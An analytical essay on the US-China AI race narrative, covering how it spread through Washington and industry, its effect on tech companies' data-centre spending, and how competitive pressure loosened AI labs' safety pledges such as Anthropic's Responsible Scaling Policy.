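Up to this point the race was mainly about markets and weapons. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in 2021 and 2022 people in Washington who had worried about anyone misusing advanced AI began to worry about China in particular, and about what it might do if it reached AGI first. Liu writes that three ideas spread among officials after ChatGPT's release in November 2022: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and it would bring a decisive strategic advantage.

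These ideas came largely from researchers and philanthropists who had nothing to sell to the Pentagon. Jason Matheny, one of the officials whose work led to the export controls of October 2022, had studied existential risk at Oxford before he joined Schmidt's commission. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, overlapped with him at CSET or in the White House science office. Open Philanthropy funded CSET, RAND, and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Many people in this network feared AGI before they became preoccupied with China.

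Biden's officials seem to have meant what they said about racing China on AI. Two Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that his senior staff, who were "unusually blunt in private", had calculated every move to stop China from getting there first. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces the passage. This isn't proof, since officials also use private briefings to send messages, but officials who used China only as a public excuse would have less reason to talk about it constantly in private.

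The proposal for a "Manhattan Project" shows how an idea could move from the industry's social circle into government. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, says that people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years. It became widely known in June 2024 through an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who urged the United States to stay ahead of China. Later that year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" effort to Congress. The timing suggests that the essay influenced the commission but doesn't establish it, and the commission's job is already to look for dangers from China. Aschenbrenner also started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, and reportedly now manages more than $1.5 billion. These investments follow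 his own forecast, which suggests that he believes it and that he profits when others do.

By 2025, invoking the race narrative was a standard way to address the new Trump administration. The day after attending the inauguration, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." A code at the bottom linked to a letter with a five-point plan.

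OpenAI's response later that year to the White House's request for advice on its AI Action Plan is the clearest example of how far the argument can be stretched. By Liu's count, it mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every policy proposal. It gives beating China as the reason to build data centres faster, increase government use of AI, and relax copyright limits on training material. The case for data centres does depend partly on what China is doing, because computing power matters in any contest over frontier models. Government purchases of AI have much less to do with China, but they bear directly on OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI has reason to want all of these policies even without a Chinese rival, so the rivalry probably didn't determine what it asked for.

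The submission also switches between different races. It warned of "a Chinese Communist Party (CCP) determined to overtake us by 2030", as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes it. The 2017 plan set that date as a target for leadership in AI generally. Eight years later, the submission used it as a deadline in a struggle between democratic and authoritarian AI. Google's submission, by comparison, referred to a "global AI competition", and Anthropic's to China's efforts to build "powerful dual-use AI systems", which have both civilian and military uses.

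### The project that officials could not find

In April 2026 the New Yorker reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. According to Kanchwala's (2026) summary of the report, *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, Altman answered a request for evidence with "I've heard things". He repeated the claim at several meetings and promised proof, but never provided it. The officials looked into the claim and found no sign of such a project, and one of them concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

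Kanchwala does not include a response from OpenAI to this account. The company did respond to another claim in the New Yorker article, that it had discussed a "countries plan" to make governments, including China's and Russia's, compete to fund it. Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director at the time and has since moved to Anthropic, compared the plan to a prisoner's dilemma in which every country would have to fund OpenAI because refusing would be dangerous. OpenAI called the magazine's description "ridiculous" and said that staff had only discussed frameworks that might encourage countries to cooperate, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders*. The New Yorker, citing documents and former employees, maintained that the plan was real and that executives dropped it after employees talked of resigning.

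The judgement of Altman's motive is one unnamed official's opinion. Altman may have heard a rumour and believed it, especially since Beijing announced its plan that year. Whether or not he was sincere, he made a specific and alarming claim, used it to ask for money, and could not support it. In this case the intelligence officials acted like the well-informed depositors in the bank panics.

### Snyder's theory of threat inflation

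The political scientist Jack Snyder offered a general explanation for such claims in *Myths of Empire* (1991). Great powers such as imperial Germany and Japan kept expanding until they had united stronger countries against them. Snyder argued that this happened because a few groups at home gained a lot from armaments or conquest, while the costs were spread across everyone else. A shipbuilder, for example, has far more reason to campaign for a navy than a taxpayer has to campaign against one. These groups also often knew more than the public about the supposed danger, as generals do about foreign armies, so they could exaggerate it with little risk of being corrected.

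Snyder added that interest groups trade favours, so a government may adopt all their programmes at once and make more enemies than any single group intended. In Germany, landowners got tariffs on grain, which antagonised Russia, while industrialists and the navy got a fleet, which antagonised Britain. Later, the people who spread the exaggerations, or their successors, may come to believe them, which Snyder called blowback. He thought democracies were less prone to the whole process because the people it harms have more of a say.

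The theory fits the AI companies well in one respect, because a single contract or cancelled regulation can be worth a great deal to a firm, while the harm from a needless race would be spread across everybody. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes one critic who argues that the real race is between American companies. If so, the national framing is particularly useful to them, because a company that wants help against its competitors can ask for it in the country's name.

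The fit is worse on information. AI companies know more than anyone about what their models can do and how fast they are improving. Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* (2025) criticizes governments for treating AI companies' chief executives as impartial experts because of their positions, despite their obvious conflict of interest. But running an AI company gives them no special knowledge of what the Chinese government is doing. The firms' advantage therefore applies much more to the claim that the winner takes all than to the claim that China is racing. If Snyder is right, exaggeration of the first claim should be harder to correct than exaggeration of the second.

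Officials checked Altman's claim about a Chinese project, but they had no comparable way to check whether AGI was near or would be decisive. Both ideas became working assumptions in the Biden White House. They may still prove correct. AI has improved very quickly since 2022, and some of the people who warned about it early now look better informed than their critics did at the time.

### Two ways to win the same race

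American export controls limit the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. They give a better test of the theory, because companies that all invoke the race disagree about them. Anthropic wants tighter controls to keep China from building powerful AI first. Nvidia, which designs most of these chips, has called the controls "misguided" and says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has also opposed stronger controls.

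Each position suits the company that holds it. Anthropic sells access to its models, so a chip shortage in China hurts its competitors. Unlike Nvidia, it has no chip sales to lose. Phenomenal World (2025) similarly explains the move away from strict controls, arguing that American business leaders had reached "the profitability limits of hardware controls" and were looking for customers abroad. So far, this evidence fits Snyder's theory.

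Beliefs about AGI predict the split about as well as interests do. If AGI is close and will give its owner lasting dominance, keeping chips from China makes sense. If it isn't close, there may be no finish line, and winning could mean getting the rest of the world to depend on American technology. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Before they had a company to protect, Anthropic's founders already believed that powerful AI was coming. Because people's beliefs and interests mostly favor the same position, we can't tell from the split which of them explains it.

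Wang seems to have argued against his own interest in March 2025, when he and Schmidt joined Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety in opposing a Manhattan Project for AGI. They argued that China might retaliate, perhaps with a cyberattack, as Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'* reported. A crash programme would presumably have meant good business for Scale AI, and Wang's newspaper advertisement was only two months old. This is evidence against the idea that promoters of the race will support anything that raises spending, but it is weaker because Wang still wanted America to win and the government could spend heavily on AI without attempting a monopoly.

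Altman's recent statements are harder to interpret. In September 2026 he said OpenAI would welcome a slower pace of development, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump insists he's not downplaying AI risk* (2026), and Fortune reported him saying that the American and Chinese leaders would win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI. He may have changed his mind as the technology became more dangerous. But according to Kanchwala's summary of the New Yorker account, he used to stress national competition when talking to officials and international coordination when talking to people worried about safety, so the new message might partly reflect a new audience.

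The dispute over chips also shows that the race narrative can support opposite policies. Nvidia uses it to argue for selling chips to China, and Anthropic uses it to argue for withholding them. If one of these policies helps the United States stay ahead, the other probably helps China, so some of the companies warning about China are probably recommending a policy that would help it. Each company has good reason to challenge the other's argument, but neither would gain much by telling Washington that there is no race.

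Trading favours, as Snyder describes, could not settle this dispute, because the government cannot both restrict and allow sales of the same chips. It works better when companies want compatible things, such as faster data centre construction and larger government purchases. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched "Leading the Future", a political fund that has raised over $100 million to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that would help China gain superiority in AI.

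### Believers with nothing to sell

Many people hold the belief without any obvious financial reason. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, has argued against giving China access to Nvidia's most advanced chips, and Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, has written of "winning the AI race" as a national mandate, as Axios reported. *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* (Rosen, 2026) describes a hearing at which John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called China's smuggling of advanced AI chips a "pervasive threat". Politicians do gain votes and donations from the positions they take, but their careers don't depend on chip prices.

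Government officials may also have wanted this story before the industry offered it. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, He and Heeks's review of the academic and policy literature, found that state actors and commentators drive the framing, although critics also point to commercial interests. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Liu that it is an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. Lobbyists would have little reason to invoke China if officials were not already worried about it. The companies may often have been telling officials what they already thought, although Liu's headline describes Silicon Valley selling the race to Washington.

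Independent evidence also supports part of the claim. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) calls China the main American competitor in AI and describes a broad national effort that includes state-backed industrial policy, leading technology firms and a large scientific workforce. In a debate that IT Brief UK covered, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund, who thinks chip controls help the United States, quoted the head of DeepSeek as saying that his company's problem was never money but "bans on shipments of advanced chips". Because the remark comes from a Chinese executive and not an American lobbyist, it is good evidence that a leading Chinese laboratory wants to compete at the frontier. It does not show whether the Chinese state is trying to reach superintelligence first.

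Still, the evidence for the race is weaker than the number of respectable people who believe in it suggests, because many of them learned about it from each other or from the same reports, not by separately observing what China is doing. Schmidt's commission, CSET and the Biden White House shared staff, and CSET and RAND shared a funder. Liu's critique comes from a publication with the same funder, which suggests that the funder did not dictate one conclusion.

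## How the narrative affects investment

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion in 2025 on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets. By the spring of 2026 they planned to spend about $725 billion that year, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. If the race narrative affects investment, it should help to explain this spending, but its effect is hard to isolate because a company would build much the same data centre whether it feared China, feared its American competitors or had customers waiting.

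### How a promise becomes a requirement

Since the 1990s, sociologists have studied how claims about a technology's future attract money. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that promises "are converted into requirements". For example, if an engineer says that a new membrane could purify water cheaply, and managers and funders believe it, they write the goal into their plans, and someone then has to account for any delay. Expectations can also protect work that has already begun, as Van Lente found in a research project at the chemical company AKZO, where they also shaped the research agenda. A project that survives can then produce new promises, which need new money.

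Van Lente also studied the worldwide race to develop high-definition television. In 1989 the manufacturer Zenith and the American Electronics Association told the US government that the country would fall behind in high technology unless it matched Japanese and European programmes, according to the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank that opposes subsidising such programmes. The Bush administration preferred to leave the matter to the market. American companies then developed digital systems that made the Japanese and European analogue standards obsolete. So a government can decline to treat a rival's programme as a requirement, and the United States seems to have lost nothing by doing so in this case.

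*The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) is among the works that shaped the field. Its researchers call expectations "performative", meaning that people who portray a future start doing things, such as investing, that help bring it about (Nerlich, 2017). A promise of AGI differs slightly from the rumour about Merton's bank, which was false when it began. The promise is only unproven, and enough money might make it true.

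Brown and Michael (2003) argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* that expectations should matter most when a technology has yet to prove its value but still needs funding. If they are right, expectations should explain more of the investment in laboratories pursuing AGI than of the investment in cloud companies with paying customers.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) applies these ideas to AGI. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but "deep hype" concerns a future so vague and distant that nobody can check the promise now, so it can attract money for much longer. AGI has no agreed definition or date, so there is no day on which investors could declare that it had failed to arrive. Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly settled on a financial definition, under which AGI will exist once it generates at least $100 billion in profits.

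A vague promise can also make investors wait. In the 2000s, companies that heard nanotechnology would transform everything often held back until somebody else had found a product that people wanted. A rival probably makes the most difference when the promise is vague. If AGI might come in 2028 or 2045, nobody has a strong reason to build this year unless someone else could get there first.

Belsunces Gonçalves analyses statements by industry leaders rather than spending, so the paper shows how such promises could attract money but not how much they attracted. Belsunces Gonçalves also treats AGI as almost entirely speculative and lacking a clear path to profit. That view is harder to defend now that the systems built on the way to AGI are selling well.

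### Public money

The Pentagon's requests for AI funds are the most direct case of public spending that officials and contractors justified by pointing to China, but they are tiny compared with private spending. The 2024 request was $1.8 billion, while the four technology companies' capital spending that year was about $250 billion, according to the totals in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally.

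The US government has increased its spending on industrial policy. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to subsidise chip manufacturing in the United States, and its supporters argued for it partly as a way to compete with China. They also wanted to avoid another chip shortage like the one that shut down car factories during the pandemic, so the race doesn't explain all of the spending.

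Most of the government's help with AI data centres has taken another form. Stargate, the $500 billion plan that President Trump announced with OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle in January 2025, relies on private money. Trump endorsed it and promised to help the companies get electricity. Belsunces Gonçalves treats it as a leading example of a project that its backers justify by the need to stay competitive. In the AI Action Plan, which opened by announcing a race, the administration promised faster approval of infrastructure and more government purchases of AI. These measures look small in a budget, but a permit or a grid connection can be worth more to a developer than a grant if the alternative is waiting several years for power.

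Other governments have put up money too. *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues, 2026) lists an $8 billion Chinese national fund for AI, an $11 billion technology fund from China's largest state-owned bank, and a European plan to invest €20 billion in AI "gigafactories", all within a single year. The paper presents these, along with a large investment plan by Alibaba, as a deliberate push in a global arms race. It is itself an example of the last step of the loop, because it uses the commitments as evidence that a race is on. But the race narrative rarely includes Europe as a contender, and a simpler explanation for European spending on data centres is that governments there don't want to depend on American ones.

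### Investors who back the promise

Belief in AGI most clearly affects the laboratories' funding. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion from SoftBank and others, with the stated aim of advancing AGI research. Belsunces Gonçalves calls it the largest private funding round any technology start-up had raised. Investors were hardly paying for current profits. Some presumably believed in AGI, while others may have bought only because they expected later investors to believe in it.

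Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund shows how a race narrative can become an investment strategy. His essay *Situational Awareness* called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy capacity, and his fund of the same name invests mainly in the companies that would supply it. When a fund like this buys existing shares, the money goes to the sellers, not the company. But if enough investors buy, the share price rises and the company can raise new money on better terms. In May 2026 Transformer put the fund at over $1.5 billion, about 0.2% of what the four large companies planned to spend that year, so its purchases can't have had much effect. The essay may have had more effect by persuading people with much larger budgets to take a trillion-dollar build-out seriously, but nobody has measured that.

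Chinese laboratories have attracted far less investment than American ones. Zhipu AI, whose chief executive also says he wants to build AGI, had raised about $2 billion, including its stock market listing, when Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues report $109.1 billion of private investment in American AI in 2024, nearly 12 times the Chinese figure. That comparison leaves out China's state funds. It also leaves out what companies in both countries spend from their own revenue, which now makes up most of the money.

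### Companies afraid of building too little

The four companies have revised their plans several times in 2026. Fitzgerald gives these figures, in billions of dollars:

| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | As of July | As of October | Spent in July–September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 | 78.7 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 | 51.4 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 | 45.2 |
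| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 | 34.9 |
| Total | over 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 | about 210 |

Not all of this spending is for AI, since Amazon's total, for instance, includes warehouses. Third-quarter spending was still 84% higher than a year earlier, and the companies expect to spend more in 2027. Bank of America forecasts that the largest data centre companies will spend as much as $1,163 billion that year, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

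No Chinese total covers the same kinds of spending over the same period. The closest comparison is between two cloud businesses. In early 2025 Alibaba announced a plan to spend $52 billion over three years on cloud and AI infrastructure, and it has since said it will spend more. Amazon's cloud division spent $51.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Building costs are lower in China, so the gap in capacity is smaller than the gap in dollars, but only an enormous cost difference would close it. If the American companies were spending only to match China, they could have stopped long ago. Someone who thinks the race must be won can reply that the aim is to stay well ahead and that the spending is why America leads.

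The companies have a better reason to watch each other. Sundar Pichai, the head of Alphabet, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. Some invented numbers show how this can be reasonable. Suppose a data centre will lose $50 billion if demand for AI disappoints. If a company doesn't build it and the demand comes, customers leave for competitors that did build, which costs the company $200 billion. If p is the chance that the demand comes, building loses $50(1 − p) billion on average and waiting loses $200p billion. Building is therefore the better choice whenever p is above 20%, even if the company thinks the data centre will probably lose money.

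Suppose that no competitor is building. Customers then have nowhere else to go, so waiting costs only $25 billion in delayed sales, and building is worthwhile only when p is above two thirds. For any p between 20% and two thirds, each company builds if it expects the others to and waits if it doesn't, as in the stag hunt. A spending race can therefore sustain itself among companies in the same country, even without any talk of China.

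Meta has come closest to telling investors that it is spending because of a belief about superintelligence. In October 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said that the company should build capacity early in case superintelligence arrived as soon as the most optimistic forecasts predicted. If it came later, he said, Meta could use the extra computing power in its existing business. Fitzgerald counted no mentions of superintelligence in Amazon's or Alphabet's discussions of results in October 2026. Amazon described "a once in a lifetime opportunity" and said that its cloud revenue could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

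These statements call for some caution, because executives choose arguments to suit their audience, such as revenue for shareholders and China for officials. An executive who privately expected superintelligence might well talk to analysts about cloud contracts.

### What DeepSeek changed

DeepSeek released R1, its reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. R1 seemed to undermine the promise that justified the spending, that whoever had the most computing power would have the best AI. According to Bakhtiarifard and colleagues, training V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time, compared with 30.8 million for a similar model from Meta. DeepSeek also used a weaker chip, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

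Investors at first concluded that AI companies would need fewer chips. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, taking nearly $600 billion off its market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. In Washington, people took R1 as proof that China was close behind. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said it showed "that the race was very competitive" and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI.

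The large companies did not cut their plans. Two days after Nvidia's fall, Meta confirmed that it would spend $60–65 billion in 2025, far more than the year before. In early February Alphabet announced $75 billion and Amazon about $100 billion. Companies plan such budgets months ahead, so two weeks may have been too short a time to change them. But Alphabet raised its plan in July and again in October, to more than $90 billion, and the four companies together spent over 60% more in 2025 than in 2024.

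This counts against a simple version of the deep hype account, in which the spending depends on a story that bad news could discredit. It fits a version in which believers reinterpret the news and keep spending. But it also fits the other explanations. If a company thinks a rival has caught up, it has a reason to spend more, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race. If AI becomes cheaper, people use more of it, and total demand for chips can rise. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, made this argument about cheaper AI on the day Nvidia's shares fell.

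Bakhtiarifard and colleagues think that is what happened. DeepSeek's success encouraged other developers to build reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate text before they answer. An answer of 80 tokens (words or pieces of words) might need about 800 tokens of reasoning. If the energy used per token falls by 90% while the number of tokens rises tenfold, the saving disappears. This is an illustration, not a measurement of the whole industry, but it shows how a more efficient model could leave Nvidia with more business. Investors turned out to be wrong on 27 January, but R1 was a poor test of whether fear of China drives spending, because both fear and demand would be expected to raise it.

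### How much belief explains

Customer demand is real and growing quickly. Google Cloud's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $30.7 billion, 103% more than a year earlier, and its operating profit roughly tripled to $11.1 billion (Asianet Newsable, *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours*, 2026). Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew by 48%. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, 2026). Microsoft lowered its 2026 plan by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

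Some of this demand also depends on belief in AGI. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its backlog of commercial contracts. OpenAI pays for computing partly with money from investors who expect AGI. Microsoft records that money as revenue and can cite it as a sound commercial reason to build more. An outsider can't tell how much of the demand would remain if those investors stopped expecting AGI.

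Easy access to capital also explains part of the boom, though less than it used to. In the first nine months of 2025, the four companies took in $401.7 billion in cash from operations and spent $257.4 billion on property and equipment. In the same months of 2026, they took in $498 billion and spent $496.7 billion, according to the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Alphabet and Meta stopped buying back their own shares, after spending over $66 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2025. In one quarter, Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion and sold $12.4 billion of new shares. The four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months. Lenders still regard the companies as safe borrowers, which keeps their borrowing costs down, but the companies can no longer pay for everything out of current income.

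Shareholders have begun to object to the spending. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% after its October results, erasing $500 billion of market value, although disappointing growth in its search business also contributed. Amazon's fell by about 7%. Neither company reduced its spending plan for 2026, and both said they would spend more in 2027, so their executives were evidently not just following the stock market. They may have had good information about future orders, or they may have been more afraid of falling behind than their shareholders were.

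The companies' published accounts don't show how much the race narrative affects their spending. Alphabet says that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the quarter went to servers and networking equipment and 35% to data centres. It doesn't say how much of that equipment will train frontier models and how much will serve customers, and the same chips can often do both. Even a perfect breakdown wouldn't show what the companies would have spent if nobody had talked about a race.

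On the available evidence, the race with China probably explains only a small part of the four companies' spending. They compete with each other for customers who are paying now. The China narrative has probably had more effect on the help they get from Washington, such as faster permits. Broader beliefs about AI's future explain much more of the spending, above all in the laboratories and at Meta, and fear of American competitors increases how much companies spend acting on those beliefs. This is roughly what one would expect from Brown and Michael's argument.

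A great deal of the spending would also go ahead if everyone stopped believing in a race, because the companies have already signed the contracts. At the end of September 2026 Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, mostly over several years, and had $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. In the same month the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the cloud companies' biggest customers, called for slower development of frontier AI, but the cloud companies' combined spending plan for 2026 hardly changed. Only a few weeks had passed, though, and slower frontier development need not mean fewer data centres.

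## How the narrative affects caution in laboratories and in law

People who believe in an AI race may also take fewer precautions, or ask less of the companies they regulate. In the laboratories, the idea of a race is older than the fear of China. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", two years before he reportedly told intelligence officials that China had one. Altman and Musk were among the founders of OpenAI that December, and the email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against the company.

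### Every founder's careless rival

Others soon came to see OpenAI as the careless rival. According to Transformer, researchers alarmed at its pace left to found Anthropic. Anthropic has described its strategy as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier rather than leave it to others. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. That July he launched his own laboratory, xAI. He said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but this didn't seem realistic, so xAI would try to build it well.

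The founders of all three companies started them partly because they believed that somebody would build powerful AI whatever they did, and that they would be more careful than whoever else built it. The first belief was reasonable even in 2015, because Google had recently bought DeepMind, which openly aimed to build AGI. By 2023 the belief was much safer, partly because OpenAI had helped make it true. Unlike the belief in Merton's bank example, it was never clearly false. It comes closer to meeting Biggs's looser test, because a founder who thought AGI could wait might have left Google with one fewer competitor.

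The second belief can't be true of everyone who holds it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance of disaster if one of the existing laboratories builds powerful AI first, and a 10% chance if a careful newcomer does. If the newcomer has a one in four chance of being first, and its arrival changes nothing else, the overall risk falls to 25%. But another competitor also makes everyone hurry. If the extra pressure adds more than 5 percentage points to everybody's risk, founding the laboratory has made a disaster more likely. A founder who overrates his own caution or his chance of winning will get this calculation wrong, and people who overrate both are the most likely to start a company.

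In Armstrong and colleagues' model, all teams have the same attitude to risk, so a new team adds competitive pressure without being more cautious than the others. If no team knows its own or any other team's capability, enmity is total and the maximum capability is 2, two teams take no risks. Adding a third team raises the probability of disaster to 33%, and a fourth raises it to 50%.

The model leaves out a newcomer's influence on its competitors. Anthropic wanted other developers to copy its safety policy and hoped such policies would eventually shape the law, and both happened to some extent. If a newcomer persuades its competitors to be more careful, its entry could reduce the risk in the example instead of adding 5 points.

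Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a reason for building AI that doesn't require a race. He argues that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, so when many actors can build powerful AI, it matters enormously how they do so. This is a good reason for a careful person to work on AI, but not to work on it quickly. The case for speed also depends on the claim that a careful developer has much influence only at the frontier. Amodei has also appealed to the fear of foreign rivals, telling Congress in July 2023 that an American pause in AI development would only "hand over its power" to adversaries with different values.

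### Safety commitments that depend on rivals

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, setting out levels of dangerous capability and the protections each would need. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, explains that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

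Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, the company would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one that was as good or better. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* adds that Anthropic would no longer pause if it believed it had no lead. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, still has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

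Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also blamed politics, writing that policy had "shifted toward prioritising AI competitiveness and economic growth" and that the federal government had made little progress on safety. If that is right, the race narrative in Washington weakened Anthropic's caution indirectly, by removing the prospect of a law that would bind every developer.

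A member of Anthropic's board defended the change as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor. The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew the Sirens' song would make him want to steer towards them. Critics could reply that a pledge to pause serves the same purpose as the ropes, and matters most when competitors are moving ahead quickly. Some critics complained that Anthropic had presented the first pledge as unconditional, when it could have said from the start that it would pause only if others did. City AM reports that the changes were part of the reason Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left the company.

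The 2026 change was less of a break than these critics suggest. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy already had a footnote under which the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the risk publicly and press the US government to act. In 2026 it moved the condition about rivals from a footnote to the centre of the policy.

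OpenAI has a similar clause. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework said that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. It reasoned that a safeguard achieves less when the same capability is available elsewhere. This is often true of a model that helps people build weapons, because a malicious user can switch to another model, but it is much less true of losing control of a model, because a second uncontrolled system adds to the danger.

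In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when everyone's capability is known, the leader's best strategy is to take precautions only in proportion to its lead. Anthropic's rule resembles this strategy. It is sensible for each company individually, but in the model, two equally capable teams with full enmity always end in disaster.

Clauses like these also make each company's safeguards depend on its beliefs about the others. One careless release could lead several companies to loosen their rules. Each company judges for itself whether a rival's model is comparable and how well the rival has protected it. Companies usually know little about each other's internal safeguards, so one could lower its own because it wrongly believes a rival has done so. That belief might then become true, because the next company would be right to think that its competitors had become less careful.

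A conditional promise can do good, though. In a stag hunt, two cautious players need to tell each other "we will be careful if you are." The two companies' clauses fall short of this because they mainly describe what happens when somebody else is careless.

These policies are the best evidence so far of race dynamics, because the companies say their precautions depend on what their rivals do. They could still be citing competitors to excuse a choice they wanted to make for profit. A weaker written commitment doesn't always lead to less cautious conduct, since Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The competitors that mattered most to these companies were American. City AM's list of Anthropic's competitors has OpenAI, Google and xAI first, followed by smaller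 Chinese developers.

### The Regulation Sacrifice

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, criticises a similar argument about whole countries, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters think that gaining a month helps national security more than any reduction in risk from regulation, so a country should "win first, tidy up later". Abiri argues that if each government drops its rules for fear of the other, both will face the same new dangers and neither will have a lasting lead.

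Abiri accepts the aim of national security and asks whether deregulation would achieve it, rather than trying to prove that the race is imaginary. Deregulation would do so only if a lead lasted, if regulation slowed companies enough to matter, and if being first brought more security than careless deployment took away.

Abiri's evidence on the first condition comes mostly from comparisons between American and Chinese models. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in one year. The gaps narrowed even though America has far more computing capacity. Abiri attributes this to cheaper computing, openly published models, and researchers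 taking their knowledge to new jobs.

These figures probably make the two countries look closer than they were. By the end of 2024 the best models were scoring near the top of MMLU, so a better model could not score much higher. Chatbot Arena voters mostly judge ordinary answers, not skills such as doing research or breaking into a computer network. Abiri also reports that the price of running a model of a fixed quality fell 280-fold in two years. That is good evidence that followers can cheaply match an old model, but weaker evidence that they can match the newest one.

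He admits that giving up safety rules might be rational if a lead of even a year were decisive, so people who expect an intelligence explosion can accept all his figures and still want to race. The figures are a serious problem for everyone else who wants to race. For example, a politician who wants fewer rules to help American companies sell more chatbots has to explain why a lead of a few months is worth a permanent loss of protection.

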